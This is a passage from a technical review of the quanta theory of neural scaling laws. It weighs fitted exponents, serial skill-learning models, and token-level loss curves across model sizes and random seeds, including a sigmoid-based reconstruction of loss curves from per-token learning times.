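The floor has an even larger effect on the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues' α_N of 0.076 and the refit's 0.35 could describe nearly the same curve. In the refit, a model with unlimited data has a loss of 2.61 nats at 100 million parameters and 2.17 at 1 billion, and the floor accounts for 1.82 nats of each. A power law without a floor that passes through those two points has an exponent of 0.08. For data, the same calculation between 1 and 10 billion tokens gives 0.10 instead of 0.37. The theory's exponents apply only to the reducible loss, so the Kaplan and Pythia rows, which describe the whole loss, don't test the theory directly.

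The measured exponent also depends on how parameters are counted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) added the same constant to every Chinchilla model's parameter count and refitted the law. As the constant went from about −40 million to +40 million, α_N rose from 0.20 to 0.48. The smallest model has only 42 million parameters, so the constant changes its count by a much larger proportion than a large model's. In practice, some studies leave out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. The paper cites work by Pearce and Song in which including them raised α_N from 0.135 to 0.366. The quanta theory doesn't specify which parameters count toward a model's capacity for quanta.

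A fit can also go wrong if the runs don't vary enough. If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, N and D always rise together, and the fit can't separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compared two sets of runs, one in which N and D rose together and one in which they varied more freely. On Wikipedia text, the fitted multiplier A was 4.26 million for the first set and 239 for the second.

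Careful fitting doesn't remove all the ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs, including Chinchilla's, and looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. When they extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest training run, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this difference arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. But in an artificial example, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the smallest possible error still differed by a factor of 75.

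*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fixes the exponents in advance and fits the Chinchilla data with only a floor and one multiplier each for width, depth and data. If exponents are universal, they can't depend on how often a particular body of text uses each skill.

### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The best way to divide a compute budget provides a test that doesn't require the floor. Training compute C is roughly proportional to N × D. An efficient run has just enough data to learn the quanta that the model has room for. N is then proportional to the number of quanta n, D to n^(1+α), and C to n^(2+α), so

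N ∝ C^(1/(2+α))

This exponent is always below one half, so the best dataset size should grow faster than the best model size. For α = 0.35, the exponent is 0.43.

Measured values are scattered around one half. The Chinchilla refit implies 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, and the later reanalysis of Chinchilla found about 0.50. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists values of 0.450, 0.524 and 0.578 that DeepSeek measured on different datasets. The 0.450 value would fit the theory with α = 0.22, but the other two would require a negative α.

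This counts against the simple theory if α is near 0.35. If α is 0.08, the predicted exponent is 0.48, and most of these measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 0.48 from 0.5.

### Learning skills one after another

*Physics of Skill Learning*, which Michaud co-wrote, proposes a correction to the original theory. That theory assumes that a network works on all its skills in parallel, so a skill that is a tenth as common takes ten times as long to learn. In the paper's test with two parity tasks and the Adam optimiser, the rarer task took only about twice as long as the common one. The network began to improve quickly on the rarer task only once it had finished learning the common one, a pattern the paper calls the domino effect.

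The effect is clearest with sign gradient descent, a simplified form of Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. At first the common skill has the larger gradient, so it determines the direction for almost every parameter. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's gradient vanishes and the rare skill determines the directions. The steps are still as large as before, even though the rare skill's gradient is small.

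In the domino model, skills are learned strictly one after another, and each takes the same time. The number of skills learned is then proportional to the number of steps S, so the reducible loss falls as S^(−α) and α_S equals α_N. The Chinchilla refit is close to this, with exponents of 0.35 for parameters (N) and 0.37 for data (D). The data exponent is comparable to α_S because those models mostly saw each token once, so more data also meant more training. The domino model also implies that N and D grow equally fast with compute, in line with the measured exponents near one half.

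However, the domino model assumes that each skill is much more common than the next. With α = 0.35, the 100th skill is only 1.4% more common than the 101st. In the simulations, too, the effect was clear only for the first few skills or for very steep frequency distributions.

The same paper's resource model doesn't need that assumption. Skills share a fixed capacity for learning in proportion to their gradients. If u_i is the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, then

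du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (Σ p_j u_j + w)

where η is the overall learning speed and w represents capacity lost to noise. When w is zero, the rates for all the skills add up to η. Total skill therefore grows at a constant rate, which again gives α_S = α. But no skill has to arrive suddenly. The solution is u_i = e^(−p_i c), where c increases during training, so each skill improves gradually, as in the simplest gradual theory. When w is above zero, reaching a given c takes extra time proportional to w c. In a long enough run this extra time dominates, and the exponent returns to α/(1 + α). The model therefore allows any effective exponent between α/(1 + α) and α, depending on the optimiser and the noise.

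The more detailed geometry model represents each skill as a direction in the network's parameter space, and the network learns a skill by moving its parameters along that direction. If there are more skills than dimensions, the directions overlap, and learning one skill can help or harm another. *Physics of Skill Learning* simulated 1,000 skills with frequencies inversely proportional to their rank. This corresponds to α = 0, for which the quanta and domino models predict no power-law improvement. The simulated α_N was about 0.34, the same as Chinchilla's.

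That match is weak evidence because it depends on an assumed frequency distribution and because the exponent for steps changed with the optimiser. The domino model has somewhat better support from real networks, but only from the parity experiments, where the exponents tended to fall between the parallel and serial predictions. For language models, the paper includes only the comparison with Chinchilla, and its authors say they are not claiming that the domino model fully describes scaling.

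Serial learning also can't explain Kaplan and colleagues' data exponent. They trained on datasets of fixed size until the test loss stopped improving, so the number of distinct examples limited performance, not the number of steps. The threshold rule should apply in this case, but it predicts an exponent of 0.071, and they measured 0.095.

### When parameters and data are both scarce

All these exponents describe the case where only one resource is scarce. When model size and data are both scarce, the smooth version of the quanta law implies that extra data helps larger models more, while the Chinchilla law implies that it helps models of every size equally.

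Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on Farseer, a public set of 404 training runs with models of up to 6.4 billion parameters, and on SK-Grid, their own set of 134 runs. They estimated how the benefit of extra data changes with model size, without first assuming a scaling law. On Farseer, the benefit mostly increased with model size, an increase that the quanta theory implies and the Chinchilla law rules out.

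They then fitted a law that can represent this interaction:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. With a = 1, b = 1/(1 + α) and k = α, it is the smooth quanta law that Xu and colleagues used. When only one resource is scarce, the exponents are α_N = ak and α_D = bk, so fitting the constants tests the theory without assuming the values it predicts.

| Runs and fitted law | α_N | α_D | Predicted α_D |
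|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, Chinchilla law | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Farseer, coupled law | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| SK-Grid, Chinchilla law | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| SK-Grid, coupled law | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The coupled law predicted held-out runs better than the Chinchilla law on both sets. On SK-Grid, its average error for runs well beyond the fitted range was 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the Chinchilla law. The SK-Grid exponents are close to the quanta prediction (0.195 against 0.185 before rounding).

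The Farseer exponents contradict the theory because α_D is larger than α_N. Farseer also provides evidence against the theory that doesn't depend on the fitted law. Videau and colleagues estimated the best number of tokens per parameter from local slopes of the loss and found that it fell as compute grew. The simple theory requires this number to rise, and the domino model requires it to stay constant.

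The table also shows how much an exponent depends on the formula. On Farseer, switching to the coupled law halves α_N, changes which of the two exponents is larger, and lowers the fitted floor from 0.45 to 0.03. Both k and the floor affect how the curve flattens, and none of the runs was large enough to separate their effects. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1 and the coupled law fit about as well as the additive one, so the interaction isn't equally strong in every dataset.

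Xu and colleagues found that their quanta law fitted their own repeated-data runs better than the Chinchilla law did. They then tested its predictions by fitting each law to the runs with 100 to 300 million unique tokens and predicting the losses at 400 million. They also fitted the laws to an independent set of runs by Kim and colleagues. The rival laws included one by Muennighoff and colleagues, which extends the Chinchilla law by giving repeated tokens and surplus parameters less and less value.

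| Law | Fitted constants | Error in predicting 400M-token runs, in nats | Error on Kim and colleagues' runs, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Quanta, adjustable sharpness | 5 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta laws had the smallest errors in both tests. This doesn't test the relation between the exponents, because both laws fix the data exponent at α/(1 + α) and Xu and colleagues didn't fit a version in which it was free.

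The fitted values of α are also inconsistent. With adjustable sharpness, α was 0.14 for Xu and colleagues' runs and 0.59 for Kim and colleagues' runs, although both used text from the same web corpus. If α is a property of the text, the values should agree. When Xu and colleagues left out the 400-million-token runs, the fitted loss floor dropped almost to zero, which would mean a large enough model could predict text almost perfectly. A formula can evidently predict nearby losses well even when its constants have little physical meaning.

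### What the repaired theory still predicts

If all quanta have equal resource requirements, the parallel and serial versions predict that α_S lies between α_N/(1 + α_N) and α_N. The Chinchilla refit is consistent with the top of that range, but the coupled fit to Farseer gives a value above it. Unequal requirements could explain the Farseer result, since they allow almost any pair of exponents, but the exponents would then test the theory only if someone measured the requirements separately.

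The serial version also no longer predicts different exponents for parameters and data, the prediction that distinguished the quanta hypothesis. Sharma and Kaplan's manifold theory, which Bahri and colleagues extended to data, already implies equal exponents without discrete skills. The measured exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 therefore fit a continuous theory at least as well as the serial version.

Changing the optimiser would be a more useful experiment than another fit to existing runs. If serial learning explains the high exponents, plain gradient descent should lower α_S towards α_N/(1 + α_N) on the same text. The exponent for a fixed dataset, measured after enough training to learn everything the data allows, should stay the same. But the experiment would test only how skills compete during training, because the resource model makes the same prediction with gradual learning.

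The shared order of quanta leads to a prediction that doesn't involve exponents. A small model trained on a lot of data can have the same average loss as a large model trained on much less. If loss depends only on how far down the list of quanta a network has got, both models have learned the same quanta, so their losses should also match on individual tokens.

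## Loss on single tokens across model sizes and random seeds

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) came close to testing this prediction in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*. They tracked the loss on single tokens during the training of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text. When they plotted a token's loss against the model's average loss, instead of model size or compute, the curves for models of different sizes largely overlapped. A tenth of the way through training, the larger models had also finished learning the tokens that a 1.3-billion-parameter model had finished, while the smaller models were still improving on many tokens that the largest had finished.

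These results support a shared order of learning, but gradual theories also predict one, since kernel models learn modes from the largest eigenvalue down. Telling gradual and abrupt learning apart requires looking at the shape of each token's loss curve.

### What the curve for one token should look like

The prediction concerns one token in one document. If the token is monogenic and depends on quantum k, its loss stays at a high value until the network has learned k quanta, then drops to a low value and stays there. If the token is polygenic, each quantum it uses takes something off the loss. For a network that has learned the first n quanta,

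ℓ(n) = ℓ_min + (the sum of g_k over the quanta the token uses that rank beyond n)

where g_k is the gain from quantum k on this token and ℓ_min is the loss once the network has all of them. As n grows, ℓ(n) goes down a staircase. It is flat between steps, and it never rises if all the gains are positive.

The formula assumes that gains add up, but they did not in the hierarchical parity task, where the second of two quanta brought a larger gain than the first.

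The simple version of the theory would be less plausible if a token's loss declined steadily, with no flat stretches, if it rose as models grew, or if two models with the same average loss did well on different tokens.

### Ten million tokens of The Pile

Michaud and colleagues looked for steps in Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. They recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens from the test portion of The Pile, the English text collection used to train the models. For the six smallest of the seven models, the mean loss followed a power law with α_N of about 0.083. The largest model was off the trend, and they left it out of the fit.

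With that exponent, a model ten times larger has about 17% lower mean loss. That could mean that about one in six badly predicted tokens became well predicted, or that the loss on every token fell by 17%.

The measured losses didn't match either picture. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and they became more common with model size and over the course of training. Yet these well-predicted tokens contributed little to the mean, which was dominated by tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, to which the models gave probabilities between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000. One token at 7 bits adds as much to the total as 70 tokens at 0.1 bits.

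On sparse parity, a toy task, the losses cluster at one bit for unsolved subtasks and zero for solved ones. The losses on The Pile showed no such pair of peaks, but this is weak evidence against discrete learning. Before a network has learned anything specific about a context, it can still guess from word frequency, which gives a loss of a few bits for a comma and much more for a rare name. Some tokens also stay ambiguous however good the model is, so their loss never reaches zero. Even if each token had exactly two possible losses, those two values would differ between tokens, and a histogram of millions of tokens could look smooth.

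Curves for individual tokens avoid this problem. Michaud and colleagues inspected many of them and found a wide range of shapes. On some tokens the loss dropped once, at a particular model size. More often it fell at several sizes, and on some tokens it declined smoothly.

The curves are also coarse. Seven models cover a 340-fold range of sizes, so each is on average 2.6 times as large as the one before. A skill that improved gradually over one doubling of model size would look like a sudden drop in loss if that doubling fell between two neighbouring models. Conversely, a token whose loss fell in five or six abrupt steps would look smooth, because there are only six gaps between the models.

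### Most tokens as polygenic

If the quanta hypothesis is right, tokens that improve at several model sizes must be polygenic, and most tokens appear to be of this kind. This is reasonable to expect of language. To predict the last word of "the capital of France is Paris", a model benefits from recognising that a noun phrase comes next, that the noun is a place, and that the place is a particular city. Each of these abilities could lower the loss at a different scale.

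A decline made of many small steps is hard to distinguish from a smooth one, so a sharp drop confirms the hypothesis and a smooth decline is consistent with it. Michaud accepts this as a serious objection. The original paper already conceded that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process than to assume that most tokens are highly polygenic. It also pointed out that sorting tokens into monogenic and polygenic assumes that quanta exist.

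Rising losses should be harder to explain by the abrupt learning of skills, and they are common enough to matter. Xia and colleagues found tokens that a 1.3-billion-parameter model predicted less well later in training. In larger models, the loss on the same tokens first rose and then fell. They also built artificial texts to which a 125-million-parameter model assigned higher probability than a 30-billion-parameter model did. The texts were mostly grammatical but made little sense. All the models improved on them at first, but the larger ones later got worse.

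A defender can correctly reply that a skill that helps on average may hurt on particular tokens, as induction heads did on the first "Mrs Potter", and that a model that has stopped predicting nonsense has not lost a skill. But if a new skill can raise the loss on a token as well as lower it, a sum of abrupt steps can fit any curve.

To test polygenicity, researchers must identify the separate quanta behind a prediction without using the shape of its loss curve. Kangaslahti and colleagues took a step towards this by splitting the loss on each example according to how the parameters moved. Between two checkpoints, the change in loss is approximately a sum over directions in parameter space. Each direction contributes the slope of the loss along it times the distance the parameters moved along it, plus a correction for curvature. They chose directions in which the loss has high curvature, then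 grouped examples whose loss along a given direction changed at similar times.

They tried this on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched the position of the digit being predicted. Grouping by direction also identified the examples that require carrying, which the ordinary loss curves concealed. So a single prediction can draw on at least two skills that the model learns separately.

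This is fairly good evidence for polygenic predictions in a case where the skills are known. It is weaker evidence that the components are all-or-nothing, because Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and even a curve that bends gently has such a moment.

### Sharp drops that are only luck

The tokens whose loss does drop just once are the best evidence for quanta in language models, but some may be accidents. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, has pointed out that among millions of tokens, a few will show a sharp drop by chance. The plot has only one training run per model size, each with its own seed, and a model may happen to do well on a token for reasons unrelated to its size.

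This could easily happen. Suppose that on one token in a hundred, each run is equally likely to end with a high or a low loss, whatever the size of the model. Seven runs can produce 128 different sequences of high and low, and six of these are a single clean drop from high to low. Among 10 million tokens, about 4,700 would then look like perfect examples of a quantum being learned, and a search for the sharpest drops would find them.

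Michaud and colleagues raised the same possibility in 2023 and suggested training several models of each size with different seeds. In January 2026 Michaud published an informal check that used several seeds of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. On many of the selected tokens the models made partial progress, which a single all-or-nothing quantum doesn't allow. On some, learning did appear to be discrete. Because the tokens were selected, the check can show that such cases exist but not what share of all tokens they make up. A handful of seeds is also too few to distinguish a real gap between two outcomes from one that arises by chance.

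### How well learning curves repeat

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) provide more systematic evidence in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained the same 124-million-parameter model five times, with a different seed and a different shuffle of the data each time. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and recorded the loss on a million tokens of text not used in training. Their curves plot loss against training steps, not model size.

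The loss on many tokens suddenly fell and rose during training, and these changes often recurred in all five runs. To measure how similar the runs were, Chang and colleagues fitted a smoothed curve to each token's loss and compared the curves between runs. In the median case, a token's curve in one run was closer to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens.

That leaves about 700 tokens in a million with a closer match. But the measure compares whole curves, and tokens differ greatly in how hard they are to predict. Two curves can be close because they start and end at similar levels, even if their drops come at different times. Chang and colleagues measure timing more directly with the age of acquisition, the logarithm of the training step at which the loss first gets halfway from random guessing to its lowest point. Its correlation between runs was 0.84.

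Much of this regularity comes from word frequency. Token frequency alone explained 76% of the variation in age of acquisition, and adding five other properties of the token and its context raised this only to 78%. Frequent tokens were learned first, which fits the idea that quanta are learned in order of how often they are used. However, the frequency of a word isn't the frequency of a quantum, and the halfway point can be a misleading measure of when a token is learned. Some improbable tokens that the model never learns seem to be learned very early, because their loss dips slightly in the first thousand steps, when the model is only matching word frequencies, and then gets worse.

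Wang and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to the losses on single tokens. In their examples, the loss on the same token likewise dropped at similar times in three runs with different seeds, so chance can't explain all the sudden changes, at least during training.

The data came in random order, and the mixture stayed the same throughout. Chang and colleagues therefore conclude that if a token's loss drops suddenly at around the same step in every run, the cause can't be a particular example seen just before. Something about the model's state at that point must make the drop possible, and they suggest that some abilities can be learned only after others. That would fit a theory in which quanta depend on one another. But parameters that are useful only together can also produce a plateau and a sudden drop, even when the skill doesn't depend on an earlier one.

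Sudden rises in loss also repeated. Chang and colleagues looked at 269 tokens that the model forgot to an unusual degree at some point but predicted very well by the end of training. In 92% of these cases, the loss jumped by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. These reversals are therefore a regular part of training on some tokens, and a theory in which networks only add skills has to explain them.

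### Where runs disagree

The agreement between runs is far from complete. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs of small Pythia models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. Training followed a similar course in all but two runs, both at 410 million parameters, in which the loss spiked. Even the ordinary runs agreed only moderately on individual test questions.

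Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds to measure disagreement token by token. They compared two models' full next-token probability distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra loss from predicting with one model's probabilities when the other's are correct. They argue that correlations between runs, which earlier work had used, can hide real differences. For example, two models that rank words by frequency will have almost perfectly correlated losses, even if one makes much more confident predictions.

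The divergence changed in four phases:

- Until about step 16, all the models give nearly equal probability to every token, and the differences between them barely change.
- From step 16 to 256, they become much more alike as they all learn how common each word is.
- From step 256 to 2,000, they grow apart sharply as they begin to use context.
- After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do so faster, while the smallest end up about as far apart as they began.

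In the third phase, the average loss falls in every run while the runs grow less similar. This would not happen if the networks all learned the same skills in the same order, because runs with equal losses would then have the same skills. A looser version of the theory, in which chance slightly affects the order, is consistent with this divergence. It predicts that runs will agree on the common skills they all have and disagree on skills near the limit of what they can learn. The data partly fit this prediction. Runs agreed best on frequent words and function words such as "the" and "of", while on rare tokens they finished further apart than they had started.

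But these averages don't show how the runs differ. The divergence on a token that needs a skill will be large if half the runs have the skill and half lack it, but it can be just as large if all the runs have learned the skill to different degrees. Fehlauer and colleagues also used only 4,662 tokens and five seeds, too few to see the spread of outcomes on any one token.

### Hundreds of seeds at each size

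A decisive test would train hundreds of models at each of several sizes, differing only in their seeds, and look at how their losses on a single token are distributed. The mean over the seeds would not be enough. Suppose a share q of the runs has learned the relevant quantum, that these runs have a loss of a on the token, and that the others have a loss of b. The mean is then

q a + (1 − q) b

If q rises gradually with model size, so that more runs succeed, the mean loss falls smoothly even though no single run has an intermediate loss. Looking for runs with intermediate loss therefore helps distinguish this case from one in which individual runs improve gradually with model size.

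| Losses on one token across seeds | As models get larger | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | Runs move from the high cluster to the low one | One quantum, which each run has or lacks |
| Several clusters | Runs move down through them | A few quanta |
| One peak | It jumps from a high value to a low one | One quantum, learned at nearly the same size by every run |
| One peak | It slides through the values in between | Gradual learning, or very many small quanta |

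The third row matters because learning times vary so little across seeds. If every seed learns a skill at almost the same model size, there may be no tested size at which some runs have the skill and others don't. A single peak would then be misleading unless the models were closely spaced in size.

Clusters can also merge. Two equally large clusters with a normal spread form a single peak if their centres are less than two standard deviations apart, so a quantum worth half a bit would not produce a separate peak if the loss varied for other reasons with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits. The problem is worse for polygenic tokens. If a token's loss can fall by 5 bits and the whole fall comes from one quantum, the clusters are 5 bits apart and easy to see. If the fall comes from ten quanta worth half a bit each, and each run has an even chance of having each one, the same noise would blur the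 individual steps into a single hump with a standard deviation of about 0.8 bits.

The test therefore can't refute the claim that most tokens are highly polygenic, but it could still seriously weaken the hypothesis. The tokens with the sharpest drops in loss should be monogenic. If the losses on those tokens also formed a single peak that shifted gradually lower as models grew, their apparent steps would have been noise, and language models would no longer provide a clear example of a quantum at the level of single tokens. Two distinct clusters of losses on many of those tokens, with few runs in between, would be hard to explain if all learning were gradual. Even then, the clusters might reflect two competing ways of making a prediction rather than the presence and absence of one skill.

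The number of seeds matters most when success is rare. If one run in ten learns a skill at a given size, there is a 35% chance that none of ten seeds will learn it, while two hundred seeds would include about 20 successful runs. The public runs have far fewer seeds than that. PolyPythias has ten per size and stops at 410 million parameters because of the cost of computing. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters, but van der Wal and colleagues report that the checkpoints are not public. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used 80 to 250 seeds per setting in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* and found two clusters on some tests, but they measured whole tasks, not single tokens of ordinary text.

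A clear result on the tokens whose loss drops most sharply would still not show how much of the fall in average loss comes from such drops. That depends on how many tokens have a main drop, how large those drops are, and how they are spread over training and scale.

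## Rebuilding the loss curve from the learning times of tokens

Wang and colleagues tried to account for the whole fall in average loss, not only for the tokens with the sharpest drops. They estimated when a model learns each token in a sample of text it wasn't trained on, and found that the distribution of those times closely reproduces the slope of the loss curve. With more than 110 training runs, this is the largest direct test of stepwise learning so far. But the results are stronger evidence that models learn different tokens at different times than that they learn each token abruptly.

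### From single drops to the slope of the total loss

The method starts by fitting each token's loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that here runs downhill. If a is the position on the scaling axis, such as the training step, the fit is

ℓ(a) = ℓ_post + Δ [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The loss starts near ℓ_post + Δ and ends near ℓ_post. Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its sharpness, and τ is the learning time, when half of the drop has happened. Going from 10% to 90% of the drop takes 4.4/λ. Wang and colleagues use the formula to locate the main drop in a noisy curve, and they don't claim that losses follow it exactly. They let Δ be negative, so the fit can also describe a token that the model gets worse at.

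The downward slope of a sigmoid is a single bump, which they call a learning pulse. It is centred on τ, its height is Δλ/4, and its area is Δ. They shift every pulse so that its centre is at zero and average them all into one template, g. They also collect the learning times into a distribution, p(τ). If every token's pulse looks like g, the average loss falls at the rate

−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ

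This operation is a convolution. It puts a copy of g at every learning time and adds the copies up.

In this invented example, the loss on each of four tokens drops by 2 bits, and each drop takes 4,000 steps to go from 10% to 90% complete.

| Token | Learning time, in steps |
|---|---|
| "of" after "because" | 10,000 |
| a closing bracket in a short sentence | 12,000 |
| a surname last mentioned a page earlier | 20,000 |
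| a variable defined 300 tokens earlier in a program | 50,000 |

At step 11,000, the losses on two tokens are dropping, and the average loss is falling by 0.21 bits per thousand steps. At step 20,000, only the loss on the surname is falling, and the rate is 0.14 bits per thousand steps. At step 35,000, the average loss is flat. With a million tokens, the drops fill such gaps, and the rate at any step is roughly the average size of a drop multiplied by the density of learning times at that step.

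If p(τ) is proportional to τ^(−(1+β)), the reducible loss falls as a^(−β). The quanta hypothesis implies this kind of distribution over training steps, with β = α/(1+α).

### Three scaling axes

Wang and colleagues applied the method to training steps, data and model size. Their text was an industrial mixture of Chinese, English, mathematics, books, papers and code.

| What varied | Models | Training tokens |
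|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One model with 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion |
| Data | 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model | 1 to 35 billion |
| Model size | 60 runs, from about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion each |

For data and model size, they tuned the training settings at each point and used the best results. A token's curve on these axes therefore connects results from separate models and has fewer points than there were runs. They measured model size by computation per token because many of the models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token.

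The results were similar on all three axes. The average of the fitted sigmoids followed the measured loss. Learning times had a heavy-tailed distribution close to a power law, so the models learned most tokens early and progressively fewer later. Replacing every token's own pulse with the shared template barely changed the rebuilt slope.

To check that this didn't depend on one architecture or corpus, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with ordinary transformers of 19 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens. They tried four combinations of data and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The rebuilt slope matched the measured one with an R² of 0.955 to 0.988, where 1 would be a perfect match.

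The learning times also followed a plausible order. Models learned rare tokens later than common ones. Tokens from books, papers and general web pages came first, mathematics and factual text came next, and reasoning, question answering and code came last. Wang and colleagues also measured the context each token needs, defined as the shortest context that recovers 90% of the model's performance with the full context. Tokens that needed more context came later, and the trend continued for contexts longer than 256 tokens.

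We would expect this order under the quanta hypothesis, but some gradual theories predict it too. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, the length of context a model can use grows smoothly with the amount of data, so tokens that depend on distant text also improve last.

### Arithmetic with a known mix of difficulty

Nobody can set the difficulty of ordinary text, so Wang and colleagues also trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic. Each example was an expression of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23. The expression's length, from 1 to 10, set its difficulty, and the loss was computed only on the final answer.

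When all ten lengths were equally common, the model learned them in order, from shortest to longest. The average loss fell almost in a straight line over most of training, with no clear power law. The loss curves for single examples were unusually clean. They began near the loss of a random guess among 23 answers, stayed there, and then dropped to nearly zero. The sum of pulses again reproduced the slope of the total loss curve.

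This control shows that separate drops don't automatically add up to a power law. The method also works just as well when the total isn't a power law, so a good reconstruction does little to explain why language models' loss follows one.

In a second version, the frequency of each length was proportional to one over the length squared, so about 65% of examples had length 1 and 0.65% had length 10. The order of learning and the quality of the reconstruction were much the same. Wang and colleagues don't report that the loss followed a power law, which would have completed the argument. Ten levels of difficulty might have been too few for one to appear.

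### Training on what the model is about to learn

If learning times are meaningful, they should help in choosing training data. Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated learning times for a billion tokens. They ranked passages by the share of their tokens that the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest. The validation loss fell about 11% faster than with the original mixture.

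The gains were larger in the arithmetic task. Wang and colleagues shifted 10 percentage points of the training data from examples the model had learned early to examples it was due to learn soon. Depending on when they made the switch, the model reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. The most useful examples were always those whose learning times were near the current step. The drops in loss came earlier but didn't get stronger.

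They also replaced the answers in 5% of the examples with wrong ones. Over the next 10,000 steps, this made almost no difference if the model would not have learned those examples by the end of training anyway. If the model had learned them early, it forgot some of what it knew and its loss jumped, but the loss then fell at about the same rate as before.

Learning times are therefore more than a by-product of curve fitting, and their order also carries over between training mixtures. Among the arithmetic examples that two models trained on different mixtures both learned during the observed period, the learning orders correlated at 0.87.

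However, none of this requires abrupt learning. More training on passages whose loss is falling gradually should also help. In a second experiment with real text, Wang and colleagues fitted each passage's loss with a power law instead of a sigmoid and kept shifting the data towards the passages with the largest predicted improvement. This sped up training by a factor of about 1.12, nearly the same gain as before. The two experiments differ in other ways, and a passage's loss averages over many tokens, but a smooth curve was evidently good enough for choosing the data.

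### Would gradual curves pass the same test?

Suppose that no token is learned abruptly, and that each drop in loss takes as many steps to go from 10% to 90% complete as the model took to reach the drop's midpoint. A token with a learning time of 10,000 steps then improves mainly between steps 5,000 and 15,000, and one with a learning time of 100,000 improves mainly between steps 50,000 and 150,000. If the learning times follow a power law, the slope of the average loss has the same exponent as it would with instant drops, just as gradual and discrete theories share their exponents. With β = 0.29, the slope is only about 2% smaller in size. Rebuilding the curve with a single fixed pulse would be less accurate but would still give the right exponent.

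A match between the tokens' learning times and the slope of the total loss can't show whether each token's loss drops over 1% of the training run or over half of it. Evidence that the drops are abrupt has to come from the loss curves of individual tokens.

Some of those curves look abrupt. Wang and colleagues show 50 raw curves, five from each tenth of the training period, and a plateau followed by a drop is visible despite the noise. Simple exponential decay and power laws both fall fastest at the start, so neither would produce a long initial plateau on a linear axis. But Wang and colleagues picked these tokens for their strong signal, so the plots don't show how common the pattern is.

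*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reports nearly the opposite result from OLMo-2 models trained on different amounts of text. The token curves were noisy and had no obvious shared form, though power laws fitted a substantial fraction of them well. The familiar smooth law appeared only after averaging over enough tokens. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, reject the idea that single tokens follow power laws, based on the curves they examined. Both forms may fit many tokens tolerably well because the noise hides the difference.

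A fair comparison would fit several kinds of curve to the same tokens and score each on checkpoints left out of the fit. Wang and colleagues don't report one. One candidate curve is the gradual power law that *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* predicts. Another option is a moving average, which assumes no formula and so doesn't build in a plateau or a step. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) smooths learning curves this way.

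Noise can also create apparent steps. A sigmoid has four adjustable constants, so its best fit to a slowly falling loss curve may centre on a stretch where the loss happened to fall faster than usual. Aligning many such curves on their fitted centres would then produce a convincing drop at the point of alignment.

The same problem arises in neuroscience. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* reports that, in mice, the average signal from dopamine cells rises gradually before the animal moves. The researchers tested whether the signal on each trial was a ramp or a sudden step. Their statistical models classified about half the trials as ramps and half as steps. But when they aligned the raw signals on the fitted steps, the average was a ramp with a brief spike on top, and they concluded that the animals' movements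 probably caused the steps.

An apparent jump can also turn out to be real. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) studied people learning to sort images by a rule. When they aligned everyone's record on the moment of success, accuracy jumped from 55% to 96%. This alignment can exaggerate a jump, because the trials just before the success are by definition not very successful. So Smith and Ell simulated 676 kinds of learner with jumps of known size, ran each through the same analysis 10,000 times, and found that the human jump was real.

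Wang and colleagues report no equivalent simulation with gradual, noisy token curves. Their average pulses also appear to come from the fitted sigmoids rather than from the raw losses. If so, the sigmoid formula forces each pulse to be a single symmetrical bump. They have released the losses of a million tokens and their fitting code, so anyone can run the missing checks.

### What an average pulse can hide

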